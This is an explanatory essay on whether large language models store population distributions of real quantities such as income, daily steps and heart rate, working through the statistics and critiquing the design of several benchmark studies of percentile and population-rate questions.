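# Do language models store the distributions of real-world quantities?

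## The claim and four ways to explain it

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers adjust billions of numbers in the model until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, much of which deals with quantities that vary from person to person or place to place, such as incomes, heart rates and temperatures. A user can often learn from the finished model roughly how a value compares with others, for example that a household income of $70,000 is a little above the middle for the United States, or that 6,000 steps a day is on the low side for someone who wears a fitness tracker. How the model produces such answers is in dispute. It may store the way incomes or step counts are spread across the population, or it may use much less information.

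The best-known wording of the case for the richer possibility comes from a team at Google. In *What Are the Odds?*, Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues (2024) asked several GPT and Gemini models questions of this kind about twelve real quantities from health, finance and climate. They concluded that the real-world results suggest "some internal representation that enables modeling or interpolation from distribution parameters". Two of the team, Liu and McDuff (2024), made a slightly broader claim in a post on Google's research blog, *Evaluating and enhancing probabilistic reasoning in language models*. They based it on the models' general ability to reason about probability, and added that models seem to "effectively draw from their knowledge base" when a prompt describes where the data come from. A later benchmark, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), provides evidence against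 this, since models did poorly overall on real population distributions.

The wording of the claim leaves open whether the "distribution parameters" come from the prompt or from the model. If they come from the prompt, the representation is a skill in statistics and should work just as well for a made-up quantity. If the model supplies them, the representation is knowledge about the world. Paruchuri and colleagues seem to have had at least some knowledge of this second kind in mind. Elsewhere in the paper they write of "internal, potentially incorrect representations of real-world distributions", which a supplied mean and standard deviation can help to correct, and in another version of their abstract they describe context from which a model "can retrieve some statistics". Yet the example prompts they printed for real quantities include the mean and standard deviation.

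The models answered each question ten times with a number from 0 to 100. The authors measured how far these numbers fell from the percentiles in the data, but did not examine the models' internal workings. An accurate answer supports a claim about an internal representation only to the extent that other ways of reaching the same answer are unlikely. Judging how likely they are requires some knowledge of statistics and a rough idea of how a language model works.

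### Distributions, percentiles and shape

The population distribution of a quantity is how often each of its values occurs in a real population. Its mean is the average value. Its standard deviation (SD) measures spread, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A value's percentile is the percentage of the population at or below it. Conversely, a quantile is the value at or below which a given share of the population falls, so the 0.9 quantile of daily steps is the step count that 90% of people do not exceed. The median is the 0.5 quantile. The cumulative distribution function takes any value and returns the share of the population at or below it.

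Real distributions are irregular, and statisticians approximate them with families of smooth curves. Within a family, a few numbers called distribution parameters determine the curve. In the normal family, the symmetric bell curves, these are the mean and the standard deviation. Skewed families have one tail longer than the other. The distribution of income, for example, is skewed, with a long tail of high earners and no comparable tail at the bottom.

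Two questions that Paruchuri and colleagues give as examples show how the arithmetic goes. One asks in what percentile of the US population a person with an average of 6,000 steps a day would be. For Fitbit users aged 18 to 65, the paper's example prompt gives a mean of 8,367 steps and an SD of 3,292, and describes the data as normal. The calculation begins by standardising the value, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the SD:

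z = (6,000 − 8,367) / 3,292 = −0.72

So 6,000 steps lies 0.72 standard deviations below the mean. *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, a table from the US standards institute NIST, gives 0.264 as the area under the curve between the mean and 0.72 standard deviations from it. Half the population lies below the mean, so 6,000 steps is at about the 24th percentile (0.5 − 0.264 = 0.236). Answering a quantile question reverses the calculation. The table gives z = 1.282 for the 90th percentile, which corresponds to 8,367 + 1.282 × 3,292, or about 12,590 steps.

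The other question concerns a household income of $70,000. Here the example prompt gives a mean of $66,029 and an SD of $53,616. Under a normal curve, z = (70,000 − 66,029) / 53,616 = 0.07, the table gives an area of 0.028, and the answer is the 53rd percentile. But the prompt names a different family for these data, the Gumbel, which is skewed to the right. A Gumbel curve has a location μ, where it peaks, and a scale β, which sets its width, and its cumulative distribution function is

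F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ) / β))

Its SD is about 1.2825β and its mean is μ + 0.5772β, so one can work back from the supplied figures:

- β = 53,616 / 1.2825, or about 41,800
- μ = 66,029 − 0.5772 × 41,800, or about 41,900
- (70,000 − 41,900) / 41,800 = 0.672
- exp(−0.672) = 0.511, and exp(−0.511) = 0.600

The answer is now the 60th percentile. The mean and SD have not changed, so the seven-point difference comes entirely from the shape. The normal curve is symmetric, so its mean and median are equal, but the Gumbel curve's long right tail pulls its mean above its median of about $57,200. An income slightly above the mean is therefore higher than the incomes of well over half the households.

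We can roughly check both curves against published counts. *Income and Poverty in the United States* (Semega, Kollar and colleagues, 2019), a Census Bureau report, divides American households into brackets by their 2018 income, and 2018 is also the year of the data in the prompt. The table compares the percentage of households below each of four incomes.

| Household income | Normal curve, supplied mean and SD | Gumbel curve, same mean and SD | Census Bureau brackets |
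|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| $70,000 | 53.0 | 60.0 | about 54 |
| $150,000 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 84.5 |
| $200,000 | 99.4 | 97.7 | 91.5 |

Some of the disagreement with the last column arises because the Census Bureau report uses a different survey, with a mean household income of $90,021 rather than the $66,029 in the prompt. But the difference in surveys doesn't explain all of it. Zero dollars is only 1.23 standard deviations below the supplied mean, so the normal curve gives about 11% of households a negative income, while in the Census Bureau's count fewer than that have incomes under $15,000. The Gumbel curve still puts between 6% and 7% below zero. For daily steps, the same error affects only about 0.5% of people, which hardly matters. Storing a distribution therefore means storing its shape as well as its centre and spread. A model that had the right mean and SD for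 income, but treated every quantity as a bell curve, could do well near the middle and go badly wrong towards the ends.

### Weights and hidden states

"Internal representation" can refer to either a language model's weights or its hidden states. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same in ordinary use, whatever the user types. Anything a model has stored about American incomes is in its weights. The hidden states are numbers that the model computes for each prompt, using the weights.

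*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives a compact account of this computation. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model updates a token's vector by adding to it the output of a function of that token's vector and those of the tokens before it:

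new vector for token i = old vector for token i + g(old vectors for tokens 1 to i)

A hidden state is the vector for a given token at a given layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

These probabilities also form a distribution, called the model's predictive distribution, but it describes what the model is likely to write rather than how the real-world quantity varies. If a user asked a model the steps question a hundred times, the answers might all fall between 22 and 26. That narrow spread would not show how widely step counts vary between people.

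To evaluate Paruchuri and colleagues' claim, we also need to distinguish a model's weights from its hidden states. If a prompt states a mean of 8,367 steps and a researcher then finds 8,367 encoded in a hidden state, the model has already read the number in the prompt, so the finding doesn't show that its weights contained the number beforehand. Researchers commonly look for information in hidden states with a probe, a small model that they train to predict some quantity from those states. But as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out, a probe reveals what information is present without showing that the model uses it. Showing use requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which researchers replace a hidden state during a run and record how the answer changes.

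### Four explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a model answers 24 to the steps question and 53 to the income question. At least four processes could have produced these numbers, and they are easiest to distinguish when the prompt leaves out the mean and the SD.

The stored-distribution hypothesis, the most ambitious explanation, holds that the weights contain the centre, spread and shape of the quantity in a form the model can use for any value. The model should then stay accurate without the parameters and across the whole range, including the tails and odd values that no publication lists. Its answers should also be consistent with each other. Percentiles should rise with the value, and if the model places 6,000 steps at the 24th percentile, it should give something close to 6,000 steps when asked for the 24th percentile. A stored distribution could still be out of date or somewhat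 too narrow, but its errors would then be systematic, of the kind that one slightly wrong curve would produce.

A model might instead remember published landmark figures and interpolate between them. Many such figures exist for income. The Census Bureau's median for 2018 was $63,179, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Slowdown in household income growth continues in 2018* put the 95th percentile at $248,728. The Census Bureau report also gives finer income brackets, with 39.9% of households below $50,000 and another 17.2% between $50,000 and $74,999. An income of $70,000 is four fifths of the way through that second bracket, so interpolating gives 39.9 + 0.8 × 17.2 = 53.7, the "about 54" in the table above. This is within a point of the normal-curve answer, although it uses neither a mean nor an SD.

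Interpolating between fewer landmarks gives cruder estimates. A straight line from the median to the 95th percentile places $70,000 at the 52nd percentile, which is reasonably accurate, but it places $150,000 at the 71st, while the Census Bureau's count has 84.5% of households below that income. If a model interpolates between landmarks without supplied parameters, its answers should be good near well-known figures and worse in the gaps between them and beyond the last one. It should also do better on quantities with widely reprinted tables than on familiar quantities whose percentiles are rarely published.

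In supplied-parameter calculation, the model needs no knowledge of the quantity. It takes the mean and the SD from the prompt and carries out, exactly or approximately, the arithmetic shown above. Changing "steps" to an invented word would make no difference to the answer. If models did only this, their accuracy without the parameters should drop to that of a blind guess. A model that always answered 50 would be wrong by 27 points on average for the percentiles that Paruchuri and colleagues used as targets in their basic test (1, 99 and every multiple of ten between them). A real model could fall back on something else once the parameters are gone, so a partial drop would suggest a mixture of processes.

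Surface pattern matching requires even less of the model. The model would produce a plausible number from word associations, a tendency towards round figures or nearby examples, without using any centre, spread or shape. This would be enough to get close on both worked questions. One prompt states a mean of 66,029 and asks about 70,000. A model that answers 55 because 70,000 is slightly above average misses the normal-curve answer by only two points. In the other, 6,000 is well below the average of 8,367, and a model that answers 25 for that reason is off by about one point. If the prompt withheld the parameters, the answers should be believable but cluster on round numbers, respond only weakly to the value in the question, and shift with changes of wording that ought not to matter. This is the vaguest of the four hypotheses and therefore the hardest to rule out, because even if a researcher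 shows that one habit doesn't explain the answers, someone can always propose another.

Withholding the parameters is a good test of whether a model calculates its answers from supplied parameters. It does much less to distinguish a stored distribution from remembered landmark figures, because both would be knowledge in the weights and still available without the supplied parameters. An experiment designed to distinguish them would need to ask about values between the landmarks.

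The line between these two hypotheses is blurred. A model that stored only the median income would hardly have a distribution, but one that stored all 99 percentiles would have the cumulative distribution function for nearly every practical purpose, even though each entry is a landmark. An intermediate case is a model that stores only a mean and an SD. *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate* (Quer, Gouda and colleagues, 2020) reports a mean of 65.5 beats per minute and an SD of 7.7 among 92,457 Fitbit users. A normal curve with these parameters has 95% of people between about 50 and 81, close to the observed ranges of 50 to 80 for men and 53 to 82 for women. A model that stored these two numbers, treated heart rate as roughly normal and could do the arithmetic would be able to answer questions about any value. It would in effect have a stored distribution, made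 up of two landmark figures and the same skill that supplied-parameter calculation requires. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a model has stored and how freely it can use it.

How unusual a heart rate is also depends on the population. In the population that Quer and colleagues studied, 75 beats per minute is at about the 89th percentile. *Resting Heart Rate and Associations With Clinical Measures*, based on 875 participants in another wearable study, reports a similar mean for women, 66.6, but an SD of 11.2, which puts 75 at the 77th percentile under a normal curve. *Digital Health*, a study of wearable sensors, cites an average of 74 for women from a national health survey, which would make 75 an ordinary reading. Some of these differences come from the method of measurement and some from the people who took part. A model could store one of these distributions accurately and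 still give wrong answers about the others. It may also store the distribution over a whole population (the marginal distribution) without storing the distribution over a subgroup, such as women in their thirties (a conditional distribution).

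## Percentile questions with the parameters in the prompt

Paruchuri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2024. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The design of the tests matters more, because it limits what a good score could show about any model, and the claim about an internal representation depends on that design.

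The first half of the study used invented distributions, which exist only as formulas, and the second half used twelve quantities measured in the real world. Knowledge of real populations doesn't help with an invented distribution, so scores on the first half show how well the models could calculate from parameters in the prompt. Those scores provide a baseline for judging the second half.

### Invented distributions

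The invented distributions came from twelve families. Eight describe quantities that vary smoothly (the uniform, normal, skew-normal, log-normal, exponential, gamma, Gumbel and power law), and four describe counts (the binomial, multinomial, Poisson and geometric). The prompt named the family and stated its parameters, such as a mean and an SD for the normal or a minimum and a maximum for the uniform, but left out the formula for the cumulative distribution function. The model was asked ten times for the percentile of each of eleven values, whose correct answers ranged from 1 to 99. It was told to reply with only a number, which left it no room to write out any working.

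Over the twelve families, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong by 14.9 percentile points on average, Gemini 1.0 Ultra by 16.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo by 25.7. In the first version of their paper, Paruchuri and colleagues also reported an average error of 26.6 for Llama 3 70B, a model they later dropped. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B hardly did better than always answering 50, which gives an error of 27.

Errors vary widely between distribution families. The errors reported by family average 16.52 points, so they are probably Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. They range from 0.54 points for the uniform distribution to 28.36 for the worst family, which is worse than always answering 50. The error for the normal distribution is 2.29 points.

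A model needs little calculation to find a percentile in a uniform distribution, because every value between the minimum and the maximum is equally common. The percentile is the value's distance from the minimum as a percentage of the range. If the range is 20 to 70, a value of 45 is halfway along it, at the 50th percentile.

The normal curve is harder because its cumulative distribution function has no simple formula, and people usually look it up in a table. The model could have achieved its average error of 2.29 percentile points with much less information than such a table contains. Introductory statistics courses teach that about 68% of a normal population lies within one SD of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. These figures give seven points on the curve: the 0.15th, 2.5th, 16th, 50th, 84th, 97.5th and 99.85th percentiles. Joining them with straight lines and reading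 off the eleven test values gives an average error of 1.4 percentile points, lower than the model's. For instance, the value at the 30th percentile lies 0.52 SDs below the mean, and the straight line puts it at the 32nd.

The models could not reliably extend whatever method they had for the normal curve to other distributions. The paper lists the log-normal among the families with much poorer results. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm is normal, and the prompt explained this relationship. The only extra step is to take the logarithm of the value before standardising it.

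The models also had to give the probability that a value falls between two given numbers. This tests their consistency, because the task is nearly the same as subtracting one percentile from another. (The question left out the lowest and highest 1% of values, which changes the answer only slightly.) A model that used one curve for both tasks should have been accurate to within a few points on the uniform distribution, but the lowest error for any family on this task was 9.03 points, and the average was 21.48. The models seem to have answered the two kinds of question in different ways. They also did poorly at drawing random samples, which *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) treats as a common weakness of language models.

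The scoring also favoured models that tend to give round numbers, because nine of the eleven correct answers were multiples of ten. If the correct answer was 50, a model that worked out 46 and rounded it to 50 would have scored a perfect answer instead of a four-point error. Averaging errors in percentile points also understates mistakes in the tails. Placing a one-in-a-hundred value at the 95th percentile counts as a four-point error, the same as answering 54 instead of 50, although it makes the value look five times as common as it is. The authors acknowledge that they did not explore extreme values in depth, and that the models often overestimated percentiles in long-tailed distributions.

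### Interpolating between examples

The word "interpolation" in the authors' conclusion relates to a separate experiment, in which they added solved examples to the prompt. Some examples came from the same distribution as the question, and others came from a different distribution in the same family. All of them used percentiles ending in five, so that no example revealed an answer. A single example from the same distribution improved performance on the percentile questions by 59.14%, and such examples helped more than those from other distributions in the family.

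A model given several examples could copy the answer from the closest one. The models did better than a nearest-example baseline, which always copies that answer, and the paper concludes that they "perform some kind of interpolation, instead of simply reciting in-context examples".

The three examples that they print for a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and an SD of 10 show how easy this baseline is to beat. They place 96.183 at the 35th percentile, 101.298 at the 55th and 106.802 at the 75th. Suppose the question is about 100. The nearest example is 101.298, so the baseline answers 55. A straight line between the two surrounding examples gives

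35 + 20 × (100 − 96.183) / (101.298 − 96.183) = 49.9

The correct answer is 50, and the straight-line method gets within a tenth of a point of it without using the normal curve. The table makes the same comparison for other test values. Outside the range of the examples, the straight-line method continues the last line and stops at 0 or 100.

| Correct percentile | Value | Nearest example | Straight line |
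|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.2 | 35 | 0 |
| 30 | 94.8 | 35 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 55 | 49.9 |
| 70 | 105.2 | 75 | 69.3 |
| 90 | 112.8 | 75 | 96.9 |
| Average error, all eleven values | | 13.0 | 2.2 |

With three examples, a model beats the baseline if its average error is under 13 points. With nine, the baseline is harder to beat because its error falls to between five and six points. A baseline that drew straight lines between the examples would still do much better than that, and would have been a fairer comparison.

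A more basic problem is that the prompts with examples also stated the distribution's parameters. A model could have ignored the examples, calculated from the mean and the SD, and easily beaten the three-example baseline, since the error on the normal distribution was 2.29 without any examples. Interpolation also can't explain the improvement from a single example, because it requires at least two points. The example may have shown the model how to read unfamiliar parameters, or just moved its guesses into the right range. The paper's two descriptions of the baseline also differ. In the main text, a rule selects the nearest example, but in the appendix, the language model makes the selection, and any mistakes it made would have made the baseline even easier to beat.

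Even if the models did interpolate, they did so between points in the prompt, on distributions they could not have learned about beforehand. This would not show whether they store the distributions of real populations. However, the landmark-figures explanation requires the same ability. A model that can interpolate between two examples in its prompt might also interpolate between two published figures that it remembers.

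### Twelve real quantities

The real quantities came from three domains. The health data were average daily steps, resting heart rate, sleep duration and exercise minutes from 100,000 American Fitbit users with at least ten days of data in 2023. The finance data were incomes, rents, and electricity and water costs from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2018. The climate data were temperature, precipitation, wind speed and humidity from weather stations across the continental United States, also for 2018. The correct answers were calculated from these data at the same eleven percentiles as before, and ten answers were again collected for each question.

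They compared three main kinds of prompt. The idealized prompt gave a distribution family and parameters resembling those of the real data, but not the subject of the data. The real-world context prompt described the quantity, its source, the year and any filtering. The normal-approximation prompt kept this context, added a mean and an SD, and described the data as normal, whatever their true shape. The table gives average errors in percentile points.

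| Domain | Model | Idealized | Real-world context | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0 | 4.92 | 3.15 |
| Health | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 12.8 | 10.3 | 5.89 |
| Health | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.5 | 20.3 | 6.81 |
| Finance | GPT-4 Turbo | 8.99 | 10.7 | 5.50 |
| Finance | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 14.0 | 10.5 | 7.62 |
| Finance | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.7 | 20.4 | 7.55 |
| Climate | GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 15.2 | 4.94 |
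| Climate | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 16.9 | 10.5 | 7.43 |
| Climate | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 25.7 | 7.90 |

The normal approximation has the lowest error in every row, and it helped GPT-3.5 Turbo most. With only the context prompt, that model was close to blind guessing on climate. Given a mean, an SD and the word "normal", it came within eight points on average in all three domains. The improvement came from the information added to the prompt, since what the model had stored about American weather didn't change.

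The example prompt for temperature gives a mean of 10.643 degrees Celsius and an SD of 12.628, from which the model had to work out the percentile of 20 degrees. That temperature lies 0.74 SDs above the mean, at the 77th percentile. The paper did not include a control with the same mean and SD attached to a made-up quantity, which would have shown how much of the accuracy was arithmetic. Its idealized prompts come closest, but these generally used other distribution families, which the models handled badly.

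The paper calls it "perhaps surprising" that treating skewed data as normal helps so consistently. However, using the wrong curve introduces only a modest error. If the data follow a Gumbel distribution, exact calculation with a normal curve of the same mean and SD gives an average error of 3.6 points over the eleven values. For exponential data, which are more skewed, the error is 7.6. GPT-4 Turbo's average error over the invented families was 14.9, even though the prompt named the correct family. These models did better with a somewhat wrong curve that they could calculate with than with a correct curve that they could not. For household income, though, the normal approximation made Gemini 1.0 Ultra's answers worse. The paper attributes this to income following a power law, although its own example prompt describes the income data as Gumbel.

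Another prompt, which combined the real-world context with three solved examples from the real data, did even better on average. The examples in effect gave the model three landmark figures. A rough calculation suggests that a few landmarks can be more useful than a mean and an SD, because they carry information about shape. For Gumbel data, straight lines through the 35th, 55th and 75th percentiles give an average error of 1.7 points, less than half that of exact arithmetic with the normal curve. A low error on these eleven values would therefore not show that a model had a whole distribution available, even if the prompt contained no numbers about the population.

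### Why context hurt in finance

Adding context reduced GPT-4 Turbo's error in health and climate, but in finance the error rose from 8.99 to 10.7. The rise may be noise, since each domain contains only four quantities and the 10.7 figure has a standard error of 3.24. Increases also occurred outside finance, as context raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors in both finance and climate. In finance, it reduced the errors of both Gemini models.

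The paper reports that context did not help with every quantity, and suggests that it may interfere where a model is already doing well. Finance was indeed GPT-4 Turbo's best domain under the idealized prompt, but an error of nine points left plenty of room for improvement, and the normal approximation reduced it to 5.50.

A difference in the parameters may explain the result better. For an invented Gumbel distribution, the prompt gave the location and scale, which the formula uses. The printed income prompt names the Gumbel family but gives a mean and an SD, which must first be converted to a location and scale. A model that put the mean and SD straight into the formula would place an income of $70,000 at the 40th percentile instead of the 60th, and its average error over the eleven values would be about 13 points. If the context prompts for finance were like the printed one, this mistake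 alone could outweigh any benefit from knowing what the numbers described.

Knowing about American incomes could also have lowered a model's score. The Census Bureau's income report gives a much higher mean household income for 2018 than the prompt does. A model that had learned the higher figure and used it would have given answers further from the percentiles in the paper's data. This effect and an arithmetic error would lead to different mistakes on individual incomes, but they can't be told apart from the published averages, which combine all the incomes.

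### Written reasoning and code

Two further tests let Gemini 1.0 Ultra show its working instead of giving only a number. In the first, chain-of-thought prompting asked the model to write out intermediate steps before answering, and its errors were 6.45 points in health, 9.45 in finance and 10.48 in climate. In the second, the model had real-world context and could run code, and its errors were 6.62, 8.46 and 8.56. Both methods mostly had smaller errors than context alone, but neither had smaller errors than the normal approximation, whose errors were 5.89, 7.62 and 7.43.

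The paper's chain-of-thought result is probably among its most dated. Leading models now routinely write out long reasoning when they answer, which goes well beyond a request to think step by step.

The errors of seven to nine points with code are more puzzling. A program with the right distribution family and parameters can compute a percentile exactly, so the only error should come from the mismatch between a smooth curve and irregular data. The errors seem large for that. The model may have written faulty programs, perhaps by using the mean and SD as a Gumbel location and scale, or it may have had no parameters to put into them.

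### Did the context prompts state the parameters?

The last possibility matters a great deal for the claim about internal representations, because GPT-4 Turbo could have calculated its answers from the mean and the SD if the context prompt included them. If the prompt left them out, the model's error of 4.92 points in health reflects how well it remembered the distribution.

The paper contains evidence both for and against the context prompt including parameters. Paruchuri and colleagues write that the idealized and context conditions "both … involve a distribution description", which in this paper means a family with its parameters. They also write in a figure caption that the normal approximation "simplifies parameter content", which suggests that the context prompt already had some parameters to simplify. The GPT models' scores fit this reading fairly well, since most of their errors with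 context are within about three points of those with the idealized prompt.

On the other hand, the paper defines real-world context as the data's source, year and any filtering. Liu and McDuff likewise describe it as information on sources and time periods. The paper also says the normal approximation succeeds because a mean and an SD can correct a model's baseline knowledge, which would be an odd explanation if the model had already seen both numbers.

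The printed prompts do not settle the question. The three complete examples for real quantities (steps, income and temperature) all include a mean and an SD. Two of them describe the data as normal, so they may illustrate the normal approximation. The income prompt, which uses a Gumbel distribution, matches an extra variant from the appendix that included the best-fitting family, a mean and an SD. None of the three is labeled as the context-only prompt. The exact template for that condition would settle the question, and the public code repository named in the paper may contain it.

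*Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a different benchmark, also describes the tests in both ways. It lists the work among benchmarks that give models "explicitly specified distributions", which fits calculation from supplied parameters. It also states that such benchmarks "primarily probe distributional knowledge encoded in models during pretraining", which fits recall.

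If the context prompts did include the parameters, no main condition of the experiment tested whether a model knows a real distribution without help, so low errors cannot support the claim that it does. The remaining evidence is the effect of telling the model what the numbers describe. For GPT-4 Turbo, this lowered the error by about six points in health and three in climate, and raised it by nearly two in finance. These changes might reflect some knowledge of the world, but the prompts may also have differed in the parameters they used. The evidence is weak because each domain had only four quantities and standard errors were as large as 6.53 points.

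If the context prompts left the parameters out, the case for stored knowledge is much stronger. The errors of 4.92, 10.7 and 15.2 are all well below the 27 points of a blind guess, so GPT-4 Turbo must then have drawn some information about these quantities from its weights. In that case, supplying a mean and an SD reduced the errors to 3.15, 5.50 and 4.94, so the model was missing relatively little about health and a great deal about climate. The climate data may have been particularly hard to recall because the population is unusual. Its SD of nearly 13 degrees suggests that it consists of daily readings rather than yearly averages for each station, and few published tables would describe it.

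Even this reading would not show that the models store a distribution, since remembering a few well-known figures could produce similar scores. The paper does not report whether errors were larger for values between well-known figures, or whether the models' answers were consistent when they were given a percentile and asked for the value. Tests that clearly withhold the parameters, such as those in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, are better suited to detecting recall.

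### Later tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the percentile test on newer models, though doing so would be inexpensive. Current models would very likely do much better on the arithmetic, which would raise scores under the idealized and normal-approximation prompts but provide no more evidence of what the models have stored.

Several later benchmarks are closely related but test something different. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) tests whether models can find the most common outcome of a discrete distribution, estimate likelihoods and draw samples. *OpenEstimate* (2025) has models give percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, but these describe the model's uncertainty about a single population figure. Its prompt excludes "the variation across individual observations", which is what a population distribution describes. A model could be certain of the average resting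 heart rate without knowing how widely heart rates vary.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests frontier and open models on synthetic decision problems. Each problem contains everything needed to work out the correct belief, so that the researchers would not have to guess how a model had filled in missing information. Readers have to make that guess when they interpret the results of Paruchuri and colleagues' context condition.

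TEXT2DISTBENCH, a 2026 benchmark from Guo and colleagues, requires the model to build a distribution from raw text. Guo and colleagues took 50 YouTube comments on each of ten films and ten pieces of music released between July and October 2025, at least six months after the tested models' training data ended. Three language models labelled each comment as positive or negative and assigned it a topic, such as the acting or the storyline, and a majority vote decided the labels. Human annotators agreed with 95% of these labels. The tested models then read the comments and estimated, for example, what percentage were positive.

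The score is 1 minus the share of the distribution that a model puts in the wrong categories. GPT-5.1 scored 0.930 on questions about all the comments, so it misplaced about 7%, while a guess that gives every category an equal share scores 0.651. It scored lower on conditional questions, such as the percentage of positive comments among those about the acting (0.865), and on combinations of topic and sentiment (0.847). On a similar task in *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026), which also asks for percentages from social media posts, a significant portion of the models did no better than random predictions.

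A high score on TEXT2DISTBENCH is evidence that a model can read and count. The prompt contains the population as individual comments, so the model doesn't need to have stored anything about it. Paruchuri and colleagues' prompts with parameters also supply information about the population, but as a ready-made summary, which models tested on TEXT2DISTBENCH have to produce themselves.

In one variation, though, Guo and colleagues removed the comments and left only details such as the title, cast and plot summary. All the models still beat the random baselines. The films and songs were too new for the models to have stored how audiences reacted to them, so the models must have relied on general patterns, perhaps that comments under a trailer are mostly positive or that people talk about the singer more than the lyrics. The same could happen when a prompt names a real quantity but gives no parameters.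 A model that has never stored the distribution of American water bills might still predict that most are modest and a few are very high, and with a rough estimate of a typical bill it would do better than a blind guess.

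## Population figures recalled without help

When a prompt contains no mean, no SD and no solved examples, a model that still answers well must be using something in its weights. It might be a stored distribution, a few landmark figures or only a rough sense of what is typical. Two benchmarks from 2025, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* by Plečko, Okanović and colleagues and *OpenEstimate* by Renda, Ross and colleagues, tested models under this condition. Both compared the models' answers with large American datasets and found the answers poor. Plečko's team asked what share of a group falls into a category, and Renda's team asked for averages. Neither team asked where a value falls in a population, so their results are only indirect evidence about stored distributions.

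### One person's answer or a population's rate

Plečko and colleagues built 169 tasks from ten datasets, including the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the national health surveys NHANES and BRFSS, a survey of drug use, a survey of household finances and the FBI's arrest statistics. In 75 of the tasks, which they call low-dimensional, the model has to give the distribution of an outcome for each value of one attribute, such as salary by age or party affiliation by education. The other 94, called high-dimensional, combine two to five attributes and have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone of a given age, sex and income has diabetes. Every task therefore concerns a conditional distribution rather than the distribution across the whole population.

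The researchers asked each question in two ways. One, the token method, worded the question as a survey would for a single person: "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?", with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. They then read the probabilities the model gave to the tokens "A" and "B". If these are 0.01 and 0.03, the model's implied rate is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers repeated the question with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

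In the direct method, the researchers ask the model for the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. The model chooses from 22 options: 0%, 100% and twenty intervals of five percentage points each. The researchers count each interval as its midpoint, so "0%-5%" becomes 2.5%.

The models' apparent knowledge of the American population roughly doubled when the researchers questioned them by the direct method instead of the token method. The best average scores were 41 out of 100 instead of 22 on low-dimensional tasks, and 33 instead of 17 on high-dimensional ones. In a draft from May 2025, which illustrates only the token method, the best model scored 17.

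The token method's serious weakness is that it treats the model's uncertainty about one person's answer as its estimate of how common that answer is. Suppose a model has stored the fact that 25% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana. When asked whether "a person aged 16" has done so, it can reasonably answer "no", because that is the better guess, and put nearly all its probability on that answer. The method would then record an estimate that almost no 16-year-olds have used marijuana. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, also distinguish the probability of one person's unknown answer from the frequency of that answer across people, and argue that researchers have to check whether the two agree.

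The later training that turns a language model into an assistant could encourage the habit of giving a single best answer, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low scores. Plečko's team compared assistant models with the base models they were built from on the high-dimensional tasks. The base models did no better, and some did worse. This doesn't show that the token method is sound, because base models have also read many multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and could have learned the same habit from them.

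### What a score of 41 means

The scoring formula compares a model's error with the error of a guess that uses no knowledge:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − model's error / baseline error)

For each group, the error is the gap between the model's shares and the true shares, added up over the possible answers. The researchers average it over the groups in proportion to their size. One baseline gives every answer an equal probability. For yes-or-no outcomes there is another, which answers 0% for every group if fewer than half of all people say yes, and 100% otherwise. The formula uses whichever baseline has the smaller error. (The paper also describes giving full marks to any error small enough to be sampling noise, although the printed formula leaves this out.)

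A made-up example shows how strict this is. Suppose a condition affects 5% of one group and 25% of another group of the same size, so the overall rate is 15%. Answering 0% for both groups is wrong by an average of 15 points, and answering 50% for both is wrong by an average of 35, so the formula uses the smaller error, 15 points.

| Answers for the two groups | What the model gets right | Average error, in points | Score |
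|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 0% | The likelier answer for each person | 15 | 0 |
| 15% and 15% | The overall rate | 10 | 33 |
| 15% and 35% | The difference between the groups | 10 | 33 |
| 5% and 20% | One group exactly, the other roughly | 2.5 | 83 |

A model that stored both rates perfectly but put all its probability on the likelier answer would get the zero in the top row under the token method. The two middle rows have the same score, although one model has the correct overall rate and no information about the groups, while the other has the exact difference between the groups but overestimates both rates.

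Scoring well is even harder for rare outcomes. If 1% of every group has used a drug, the baseline of 0% is wrong by one point. Under the direct method, the nearest options are 0% and the interval that counts as 2.5%, with errors of 1 and 1.5 points, so no available answer scores above zero. This may affect scores on heroin use, one of the benchmark's topics. A score of 41 therefore doesn't mean that a model has stored 41% of the relevant information, and a model that scores zero may still have stored some of it.

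These objections don't remove the main result, because Plečko's team also used the same formula to score a simple rule that gives every group the true overall rate, whatever the group's age, sex or income. The rule scores 46 on 63 of the high-dimensional tasks. The team tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on these tasks by the direct method, and both did better than the open models. According to the team, every model's score would fall close to zero if the formula used the rule as its baseline.

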